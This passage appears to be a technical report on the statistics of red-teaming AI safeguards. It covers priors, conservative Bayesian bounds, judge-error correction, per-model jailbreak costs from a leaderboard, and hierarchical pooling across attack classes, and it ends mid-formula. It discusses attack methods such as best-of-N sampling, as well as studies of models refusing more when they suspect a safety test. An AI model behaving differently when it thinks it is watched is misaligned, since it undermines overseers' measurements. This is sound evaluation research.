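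Language models might be able to supply the prior. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) runs structured elicitation with panels of models and reports accurate, calibrated estimates across three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies. Others can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which makes the prior easier to audit, though not necessarily accurate. Unpublished red-team results from earlier systems would make good seed questions for both models and people.

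### Using the record of earlier versions

A developer usually has test results for the previous version of a safeguard. They are relevant to the new version, but less so than new results. The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, expresses this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, write it as

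π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the unknown bypass rate, D₀ is the old data, L is the likelihood of that data, and π₀ is the prior the developer would have used without it. Setting a₀ = 0 ignores the old data, and a₀ = 1 gives it the same weight as new data. For counts of bypasses, the formula multiplies the old counts by a₀.

Suppose the old version let through 10 of 1,000 attempts. With a₀ = 0.2, this record counts as 2 bypasses in 200 attempts. If π₀ is flat and the new version then blocks all 300 attempts in its own test, the posterior mean bypass rate is 3/502, or 0.60%. It would be 0.33% without the old data and 0.84% with the old data at full weight, so the old record makes the new version look worse. If the old version had blocked all 1,000 attempts, its record would make the new version look better, with means of 0.20% at a₀ = 0.2 and 0.08% at full weight.

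So how should one choose a₀? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the value that best predicts the new data. For a single unknown rate, N₀ old attempts should count as E attempts, where

1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D

and D measures how different the two versions are. If the old bypass rate was p₀ and the new one is p,

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))

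Suppose the new version has halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%. Then D is about 0.0019 and 1,000 old attempts should count as 205, so the discount of 0.2 was about right. A million old attempts would be worth only 257, because no amount of data about the old version removes the doubt about what has changed. (The formula is an approximation. Reznik checked it on rates between 20% and 50%, and it will be rougher for events as rare as these.)

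D depends on the new rate, which the developer doesn't yet know. Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread among earlier studies, and argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That margin seems too wide. By the paper's own formula, giving old data a tenth of the ideal weight typically makes the new results look half as probable as they would under the best discount. Giving old data ten times the ideal weight makes the new results look about 28 times less probable, so when in doubt it is better to discount too much than too little.

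One could instead treat a₀ as unknown and estimate it from the data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the estimated a₀ goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't settle at one even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds approximately the same for counts of successes and failures. Reznik considers only the discounting of matching data a real loss, because a huge old dataset that differs from the new one deserves a tiny weight per attempt.

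### Using the record of comparable safeguards

A company with no earlier version of its safeguard could base its prior on other companies' safeguards. This works only if it can identify which ones are comparable, and published bypass rates differ enormously. One leading model had a bypass rate of 2.9% per attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark, while Anthropic's bounty found one serious failure in about 198,000 queries. A prior centred on either figure would outweigh the evidence from a test of 300 attempts. The company would also be tempted to leave out embarrassing cases, and the FDA considers it critical that a prior built on outside data reflect those data accurately and comprehensively. Using a statistical model to estimate a prior from many groups' records at once is better than choosing one of them.

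### Taking the worst prior that fits

Bayes' rule needs a full prior probability curve over the possible bypass rates, which hardly anyone can defend. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% sure that the bypass rate is at most 0.1%", but turning it into a curve adds details that nobody has argued for. If there are few failures, those details can decide the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference, or CBI, avoids this. The assessor states only the partial belief and uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable answer. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011 for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems, and Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have extended it.

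The most useful theorem for safeguards comes from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the bypass rate is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be, after n clean attempts, that it is at most some larger value p. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts all its probability on two points, θ on ε and the rest just above p. The confidence is therefore at least

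θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A clean test favours low failure rates. The worst prior therefore sets the failure rate in the good case as high as the belief allows, and the rate in the bad case just above the threshold, where clean attempts reduce that case's probability least.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% and wants to claim that it is at most 1%. Her odds start at 4 to 1. After 300 clean attempts, they grow by a factor of (0.999/0.99)³⁰⁰, or about 15. That brings them to 60 to 1, or 98.4% confidence. An assessor who was less sure at the start would need more clean attempts to reach the same confidence.

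| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence in "at most 1%" after 300 clean attempts | Clean attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 479 |
| 50% | 94% | 326 |
| 80% | 98% | 173 |

The rule of three requires about 300 tests regardless of prior beliefs. A "conservative" method can therefore require fewer tests than this standard method if the assessor has grounds for the initial belief.

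Once a bypass occurs, the theorem also needs a floor, a bypass rate that the safeguard certainly can't go below. With a floor of one in a million and one bypass in 300 attempts, the 80% believer's confidence falls from 98.4% to 0.8%. It falls this far because she believes only that the rate is at most 0.1%, which allows it to be one in a million, and at that rate a bypass in 300 attempts would be very unlikely. If she can justify a floor of one in ten thousand, her confidence falls only to 44%.

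Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the unjustified details of a prior can affect the conclusion. With a flat prior, 4,602 clean runs justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. They then kept only the probability that the flat prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and used the worst prior that matched those probabilities. The requirement rose to about 40,000 clean runs or more, so most of the apparent evidence had come from the flat prior's shape within the ranges. They also show that, for some partially specified priors, no amount of later success can restore the claim after a single failure.

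### CBI for autonomous vehicles

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND study calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues apply their theorem to a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. The company needs 69 million miles without a fatality if it starts out 90% confident that it has met this goal, and 476 million if it starts out only 10% confident. Fatalities raise the requirement much further. In their example with one death, CBI requires 3.9 billion miles, while a flat prior requires 1.15 billion.

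Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the 90% with safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car, together with the record of how often similarly verified systems proved sound. Such confidence is harder to justify for AI safeguards, because their most important parts are usually neural networks that nobody can verify in this way. The UK AI Security Institute has also broken every system it tested, which gives little support for strong initial confidence.

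Under CBI, no amount of clean testing will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe one. Zhao and colleagues also show that the worst prior for one measure, such as the confidence that the rate is below a bound, can give an optimistic answer for another, such as the expected rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which happened, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. An AI developer would have the same problem if it counted its classifier's errors without separating blocked chemistry students from missed weapons requests.

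### Can a developer simply assume safety?

A developer who wants to release a model can choose a prior that makes it look safe. For example, a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 5,000 implies 95% confidence, before any testing, that the bypass rate is below 0.06%. If the red team then gets through in 3 of 300 attempts (1%), the posterior mean is still under 0.08%.

Such optimism is harder to spot when spread across many judgements. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small piece of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This piece had seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each part needed 99.3%. If only 95% confidence in each part were justified, and the parts were independent, only 70% confidence in the whole would be justified. They also point out that outsiders have little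 reason to trust a developer's subjective probabilities when nobody can reproduce them.

The simplest remedy is to publish the prior before the test. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of its draft guidance, FDA tells drug companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol and to document how they built it. An AI developer could do the same and state how many clean attempts its prior is worth. Readers could then see, for example, that a prior worth 5,000 successful blocks far outweighs a test of 300 attempts. RAPS reported that PhRMA, the drug industry's association, objected that noninformative priors contain less to justify. This objection is reasonable for large trials but much less so for a clean test of 300 attempts, where the choice among three such priors changes the estimate by a factor of 7.5.

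A developer can also report the result under a range of priors, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a rule allows release if the 95% upper bound is below 1%. After 300 clean attempts, the bound is below 1% under all three priors in the first table, so the choice among them doesn't change the decision. After one bypass in 300, the bound is above 1% under the flat and Jeffreys priors but just below 1% under the logarithmic prior. The developer can then calculate how confident one would have to be before testing for the safeguard to pass. Among priors with a = 1, one must have been at least 82% sure that the rate was below 1%. Outsiders can discuss that belief much more easily than the parameters of a beta distribution.

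Publishing a prior doesn't make it sensible, and a developer can also choose the range of priors. If I were a regulator, I would give most weight to a third remedy, which is to have a party with no interest in the release pick its own prior.

 

Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend involving outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Drug regulators already accept sceptical priors. According to Healthcare Economist's (2026) summary of the FDA's draft, such priors are reasonable when large effects deserve caution, for example after several failed programmes in the same field. An outside tester who has seen many safeguards fail might start from a prior equivalent to 3 bypasses in 100 attempts. Under this prior, 300 clean attempts leave an upper bound of 1.57% on the bypass rate, and it takes 529 to bring the bound below 1%. The developer then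 knows how many clean attempts would convince the sceptic. Sceptics should have to publish their priors too, since they could just as easily choose one that no practical test could overcome.

### What a prior rules out

Test data can correct an overly optimistic prior only if the prior gives some probability to high bypass rates. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every possible rate, and zero times anything is zero. If a developer assumes that the rate can't exceed 0.1%, the posterior probability of a higher rate will be zero whatever the tests show.

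Suppose the developer spreads its prior evenly between 0 and 0.1%, and the red team then achieves 5 bypasses in 300 attempts. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the posterior mean is 0.085%. More bypasses would only move the estimate closer to 0.1% and narrow the credible interval, so the developer would seem more certain as the evidence against its assumption grew.

The developer can fix this with the "robust" prior that Chen and colleagues describe, which mixes an informative prior with a vague one. If the developer puts 99% of the weight on the range below 0.1% and 1% on a flat prior over all rates, the same five bypasses are about 1,300 times as probable under the flat prior as under the informative one. The flat prior's weight therefore rises from 1% to 93%, and the estimated bypass rate rises to about 1.9%. If the test had found no bypasses, including the flat prior would have made almost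 no difference.

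## Why red-team results differ from what real attackers achieve

A prior and a set of test results give an estimate of how often the red team gets past a safeguard. Developers mostly want to know how often real attackers, such as fraudsters, hackers and would-be terrorists, would succeed. These attackers use different methods and have different goals, so estimating their success rate from the red team's is a separate inference with its own uncertainty.

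Kaur argues that a clean test puts no limit on the bypass rate in real use unless someone adds an assumption that links the two. Suppose a safeguard blocks every kind of request except one, and that kind makes up one in a million test prompts but most of what attackers send. The test will almost certainly find nothing, while the safeguard fails most of the time in use. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Few of those users were attacking anything, so the comparison doesn't show that benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

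### Seven gaps between tests and use

Differences in skill between testers and real attackers can bias the estimate either way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a test by experts overstates the bypass rate for a typical attacker. An automated search without expertise understates the rate for a skilled attacker. In FAR.AI's results, expert guidance raised the share of attacks that worked 12-fold against Grok 4.5 and 26-fold against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

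Red teams also have more time and money than some attackers and less than others. A test lasting weeks overstates the risk from the many casual attackers who give up after a few refusals, but understates the risk from a government's hackers, who can work for years.

Testers often have better access than attackers. If the developer has agreed not to ban their accounts, they can keep probing where a criminal would have to start again, so the test overstates the bypass rate. But if attackers get hold of the model itself, the test understates the bypass rate, because no test of the hosted version covers that case. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies points out that people who can change a model's parameters can remove its guardrails altogether.

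Incentives mostly make tests overstate how well safeguards work. Criminals profit from a bypass by keeping it secret rather than reporting it for a bounty, so the best methods may never reach the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a lack of safe reporting channels, which may keep even well-meaning finders quiet.

Attackers also choose their targets, so the average test result is too optimistic. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. If three equally useful models take five hours, five hours and half an hour to break, the average is three and a half hours, but an attacker who knows these times needs only half an hour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point about people who respond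 to a refusal by trying another company's model.

Red teams have to obey rules, so they can't buy stolen accounts, and they may withhold their most dangerous methods, as FAR.AI did with some of its attacks. Both limits make the measured bypass rate too low. Testers also can't follow a weapon recipe to see whether it works, so they may make the rate too high by counting answers that would be useless to an attacker. Timm and colleagues judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, which would have reduced the harm, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve.

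The seventh gap is that models may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test in its written reasoning, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned that the user might be testing its safety.

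These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers chose the prompts that produced the most mentions of testing, and some prompts may provoke both suspicion and refusal. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap to 39% against 74%. The researchers also inserted thoughts about testing into the model's reasoning to check for cause and effect, but the paper describes the direction of the result inconsistently.

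Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one that found inflated refusal rates in the model Kimi K2.5 and another that found little effect in open-weight reasoning models. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, the bias can also go the other way, since models may comply more readily when real consequences seem unlikely. Discarding every run that mentions a test wouldn't remove the bias, because a model can recognize a test without any sign of it in the written reasoning, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out. The effect on the bypass rate depends on whether tests contain cues that real attacks lack, and many real attacks probably look like tests too.

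### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use success rates to compare a new safeguard with an old one, or one company's model with another's. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful.

They call the first conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug is better. One published jailbreak paper made a similar comparison, reporting an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. The established attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, and the request counted as a success if the most promising answer passed. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success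 98% of the time.

To test how often repetition alone succeeds, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without using any attack. They sampled 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

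The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to. It fails if the test prompts aren't really harmful. The same 160 requests included ten about political activities, but complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them. It also fails if the judge makes different errors on different systems. In a hypothetical example from the paper, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

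Nguyen and colleagues found in October 2026 that red-team results can depend on how attempts are set up and how answers are scored. They tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models. One method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. In a separate experiment, they sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to a model 100 times each and counted a request as a success if the answer chosen for scoring passed. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, an AI judge with detailed instructions gave 50%, and informal reading by a person gave about 42%.

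The 96% success rate for requests in languages with little training data also came from keyword matching. When the researchers read 50 of one model's final answers, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

Checking whether a reply opens compliantly is no better a way to judge an attack's success than checking for a refusal. OpenAI now trains its models to answer the safe part of a dangerous request, so a reply can begin helpfully but contain nothing useful to an attacker, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains.

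A rate that satisfies both conditions can still be the wrong one for predicting misuse. The developer needs the probability of at least one success in as many tries as real attackers get. That is a hundred tries if attackers can retry that often without losing their accounts, or three if they are banned after the third attempt.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of real bypasses that it counts. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of failed attempts that it correctly rejects. If the true bypass rate is θ, the judge will on average report the rate

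r = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The first term is real bypasses and the second is false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges, estimating their sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from a human-labelled sample.

Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts, so its sensitivity (Se) is 0.764 and its specificity (Sp) is 0.977. If the safeguard is strong, most of the bypasses such a judge counts will be false. For example, if a red team makes 10,000 attempts and 50 succeed, the judge would flag about 38 of the successes and about 229 of the failed attempts.

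| | Attempts | Counted as bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Real bypasses | 50 | 38 |
| Failed attempts | 9,950 | 229 |
| Total | 10,000 | 267 |

With this judge, the measured bypass rate is 2.67%, more than five times the true rate, and 86% of the counted bypasses are false. The formula gives the correct rate, since (0.0267 + 0.977 − 1) / 0.741 is 0.5%. FAR.AI's check of 100 randomly chosen GPT-5.5 responses showed a similar problem. The judge in that test flagged two as jailbreaks, and both were false positives.

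The formula gives a precise answer here because the example assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly. But the 2.3% error rate comes from 8 errors in 354 failed attempts, and its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. If the error rate were 1.1%, the corrected bypass rate would be 2.1% instead of 0.5%. If it were above 2.67%, the corrected bypass rate would be negative, which in practice means that the test gives no evidence of any bypass. Running ten million more attempts through the same judge wouldn't help. Having people read the 267 flagged responses would help far more, because it would remove the false bypasses, though it wouldn't find the 12 real ones that the judge missed.

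*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes other weaknesses of the correction. If Se + Sp is barely above one, the judge is little better than a coin toss, and the correction divides by a number close to zero, which makes the result unstable. Reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. Its main results use the uncorrected rate, and it reports the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. That seems sensible when the calibration sample is small.

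An insensitive judge causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns in a working AI system. At that sensitivity, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity, and a reported rate of zero would provide almost no information about the true rate.

Repeated attempts make a false positive on any given request more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes will count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent attempts at each, even if no answer is harmful.

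### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 avoids many of these problems because it tested all four models with the same attacks, requests and judge. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are for specific technical details, with no harmful purpose stated, and half are plainly harmful.

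Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it worked on at least half. They then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half. Attacks that passed were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and had to work on at least 75% of them to count as universal jailbreaks.

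The high pass mark makes the judge's false positives almost harmless, because a 2.3% error rate won't turn a failed attack into 54 successes out of 72. Missed bypasses matter more. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real ones in the labelled sample. If it missed a third at random in the full test, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short. The search found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and part of the reason could be the judge. (The effect can't be that simple, since expert guidance did find ten in the older Grok 4.3. The labelled sample was also small, with only 60 real biological bypasses.)

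No attack qualified against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether a program assembled it at random or an expert designed it. For the other two models, the main cost estimate is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A second calculation estimates the cost for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and stops at the first one that passes a longer test. It also allows for attacks that are near-copies of each other.

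| | Headline cost | Screening attacker, by domain | Attacker who skips the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

The ranges for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leave out biology, where the estimate is over $14,000 for every model. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works, but the order of the models doesn't.

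The $14,000 figure is the estimated cost of finding one working attack if the pool contains about three. No attack succeeded in testing, and by the rule of three, about three working attacks is the most that result leaves plausible at 95% confidence. The figure therefore describes only a search through this pool. An unbreakable model would get the same figure as one that would fail against the first new attack idea from outside the pool.

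All the attacks in the pool were static, because adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, would have cost too much. The team acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static ones tend to stop improving. The expert-designed attacks don't fill this gap, because one experienced red-teamer built them from the same techniques as the random ones. They also mostly succeeded against the same models in the same domains as the random attacks (the rank correlation was 0.93 across the two weaker models).

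The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that the two weaker models are cheap to break, because a better method would only make them cheaper to break. For the two stronger models, it shows resistance to known static attacks but doesn't establish a minimum cost for an attacker with a new method. Davies gives a reason to expect such attackers, since his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences.

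### Adding the gap to the model

The simplest way to include these gaps in a Bayesian estimate is to multiply the test rate by an uncertain factor. If p is the bypass rate in the test and φ is the rate in the field, then

φ = B × p

B is 1 if a given kind of attacker does exactly as well as the testers, above 1 if the test is too reassuring, and below 1 if it is too alarming. It needs a prior of its own. Because B is a ratio, the convenient choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of B follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the uncertainties in p and B are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale:

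variance of log φ ≈ 1/k + σ²

where k is the number of independent bypasses in the test. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that B lies between one tenth and ten. Then σ is 2.30/1.96, or about 1.17. That range may look wide, but in FAR.AI's tests skill alone made a difference of 12 or 26 times. The next table shows the resulting 95% intervals for a safeguard with an observed bypass rate of 1%.

| Bypasses in the test | Attempts | Interval for the test rate | Interval for the field rate |
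|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 0.32%–3.1% | 0.08%–13% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.70%–1.4% | 0.10%–10.3% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 0.89%–1.1% | 0.10%–10.0% |
| 3,000 | 300,000 | 0.96%–1.04% | 0.10%–10.0% |

Increasing the number of red-team attempts from 3,000 to 300,000 narrows the interval for the test rate to a few percent either way but barely changes the interval for the field rate. More attempts reduce 1/k but not σ². The red team's results depend on p and not on B, so under Bayes' rule, the posterior for B is the same as its prior. The field rate therefore stays uncertain by a factor of at least ten in each direction, however many attempts the red team makes.

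Learning more about B would help far more at this point. If the developer could halve σ, so that B was uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 either way, 30 bypasses would give an interval from 0.3% to 3.3%. It could do this by measuring the gaps one at a time, for example by giving the same task to novices and experts, running the same attacks from ordinary accounts that it bans as usual, or disguising tests as normal traffic.

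Each gap can have its own factor, and B is the product of these factors. If all seven factors were uncertain by a factor of three either way and the errors were independent, B would be uncertain by a factor of about 18. The errors are probably not independent, because a well-funded attacker is likely to have more skill as well as more time. Estimating a separate B for each kind of attacker is therefore better than using one B for all of them.

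Uncertainty about B also raises the expected number of bypasses. In the example, B is as likely to be above 1 as below it, but its average is about 2, because the high values are much further from 1 than the low ones. If the test rate alone gives an estimate of 100 bypasses, the expected number is therefore about 200.

The multiplication works badly for a clean test. After 300 clean attempts and with a flat prior on p, the same uncertainty about B raises the 95% upper bound from 0.99% to about 2.6%. The developer could bring it back down to 1% with about 790 clean attempts, and could go on lowering it for as long as the test stayed clean. But multiplying a test rate of nearly zero by any ordinary factor still gives nearly zero, and Kaur's argument shows that the field rate could be high anyway. The model needs a second term for attacks that the test couldn't have included:

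φ = B × p + ν

Here ν is the rate of bypasses by methods outside the test. A test that finds no bypasses lowers the estimate of p but leaves the estimate of ν at its prior value. The developer can learn about ν by giving testers new methods to try, or by finding out what real attackers have done.

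## Sharing evidence across kinds of attack

When the total number of attempts is fixed, giving testers more methods to try leaves fewer attempts for each one. A red team with time for 455 attempts might make 200 with role play, which it knows well, and only five with images, which are new to it. It would then know a lot about role-play attacks but almost nothing about image attacks. If bypass rates tend to be similar across attack classes, the role-play results can help estimate the rate for images. A hierarchical model estimates how similar the rates are.

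### Three ways to treat attack classes

A tutorial for the statistics software Stan describes three options. Complete pooling assumes that every class has the same bypass rate and combines all the counts. No pooling estimates each class from its own results alone. Partial pooling assumes that the rates differ but come from a common distribution, so each class's estimate draws on its own results and those of the other classes.

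Complete pooling makes the estimate depend on which attacks the testers used most. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using four families of automated techniques. Against Claude Fable 5, 620 of 66,374 attempts succeeded, or 0.9%. But about 71% of those attempts used fixed disguises such as encodings, which worked 0.04% of the time, while a search that adapted to the model's refusals worked 5.0% of the time. With fewer fixed-disguise attempts, the overall rate would have been higher even though the model would have been no weaker.

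No pooling wastes evidence from other attacks. With a flat prior, five attempts without a bypass leave an upper bound of 39% on the bypass rate, however much the red team knows about other attacks. No pooling also exaggerates the differences between groups, because the most extreme results are usually partly luck. The 1970 records of 18 baseball players in Stan's tutorial show this effect. In their first 45 turns at bat, the three best players got a hit 38% of the time and the three worst 18%. Over the rest of the season, the same two groups averaged 30% and 29%.

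### The hierarchical model

Suppose that class i has kᵢ bypasses in nᵢ attempts and an unknown bypass rate pᵢ. With "~" meaning "is drawn from", the model is

kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

pᵢ ~ Beta(κφ, κ(1 − φ))

φ ~ Uniform(0, 1), κ ~ Pareto(1, 1.5)

The first line applies the model for a single safeguard's test results to each class. In the second line, φ is the average bypass rate across classes and κ is the strength of the common distribution, measured in imaginary attempts. A very large κ means all classes have nearly the same rate, which amounts to complete pooling, while a κ near zero amounts to almost no pooling. The third line gives φ and κ the priors from Stan's tutorial, where the density for κ is proportional to κ^(−2.5) above 1.

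If φ and κ are known, the estimate for each class is a weighted average:

estimate = wᵢ × φ + (1 − wᵢ) × kᵢ/nᵢ, where wᵢ = κ/(κ + nᵢ)

The weight wᵢ on the common mean is large for classes with few attempts and small for classes with many.

In the invented data below, experience with attack classes in general suggests a mean of 3% and a strength of 50 attempts.

| Attack class | Bypasses / attempts | No pooling (k/n) | Weight on common mean | Partial pooling |
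|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 4 / 200 | 2.0% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Translation | 1 / 150 | 0.67% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Long conversations | 6 / 60 | 10% | 45% | 6.8% |
| Encodings | 0 / 40 | 0% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Images | 0 / 5 | 0% | 91% | 2.7% |

Complete pooling would give all five classes the same estimate, 11/455 or 2.4%.

The estimate for role play hardly changes, because 200 attempts outweigh the prior and the observed rate of 2% was already close to the prior mean of 3%. Translation has almost as much data, but its estimate nearly doubles because the prior gets a quarter of the weight and its mean is more than four times the observed rate of 0.67%. A single bypass is weak evidence that the true rate is that low. The estimate for long conversations falls by about a third, since six bypasses in 60 attempts could be partly bad luck, but it is still by far the highest.

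No attack using encodings or images succeeded, but the estimate for images is higher because they were tested less. Forty failed attempts lower the estimate for encodings well below 3%, while five lower the estimate for images only from 3% to 2.7%. The estimate for images therefore depends almost entirely on results from the other classes. Pooling also lowers the 95% upper bound for images from 39% to about 7%, almost entirely because it assumes that images are similar to the other classes.

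Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It means that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular class to have a higher bypass rate than another. The rates may still differ, even by a lot.

### Learning how alike the classes are

In practice κ is unknown, and the only evidence about it is how much the five classes differ. Suppose the analyst keeps the mean at 3% but, before seeing the counts, treats κ values of 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 as equally probable. The analyst then calculates how probable the five counts would be under each value and applies Bayes' rule.

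| Strength κ | Posterior probability | Long conversations (6/60) | Encodings (0/40) | Images (0/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 30% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 37% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 150 | 18% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 8% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Average over all five | | 7.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

These strengths can barely be distinguished with data from only five classes. The strengths span a factor of 100 and the estimates for encodings span a factor of eight, but the data are less than five times as probable under the best-fitting strength as under the worst.

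The averages in the last row are close to the estimates for a strength of 50, but estimating κ makes extreme rates much more likely. For a sixth class from the same distribution, the chance of a bypass rate above 20% is less than one in 10,000 if the strength is exactly 50, but about one in 170 if the strength is uncertain. The chance is higher under uncertainty because a low strength allows one class to be far worse than the others.

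The prior for κ therefore matters too. The Pareto prior in Stan's tutorial gives only a 0.3% chance that κ exceeds 50, so it favours weak pooling. Applying it to the same five strengths would raise the estimate for long conversations to 8.9% and lower the one for encodings to 0.6%.

The developer would learn more about κ by testing more classes than by making more attempts in the same five. Even if testers knew all five rates exactly, they would have only five draws from the common distribution. With five draws from a bell curve, for example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value.

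### Effects for models, classes and red-teamers

The beta model handles one list of classes. Real tests usually involve several AI models and several red-teamers as well, and for these it is easier to work with the logit, or log-odds, of the bypass rate:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + Mₘ + C꜀ + Rᵣ + Iₘ꜀

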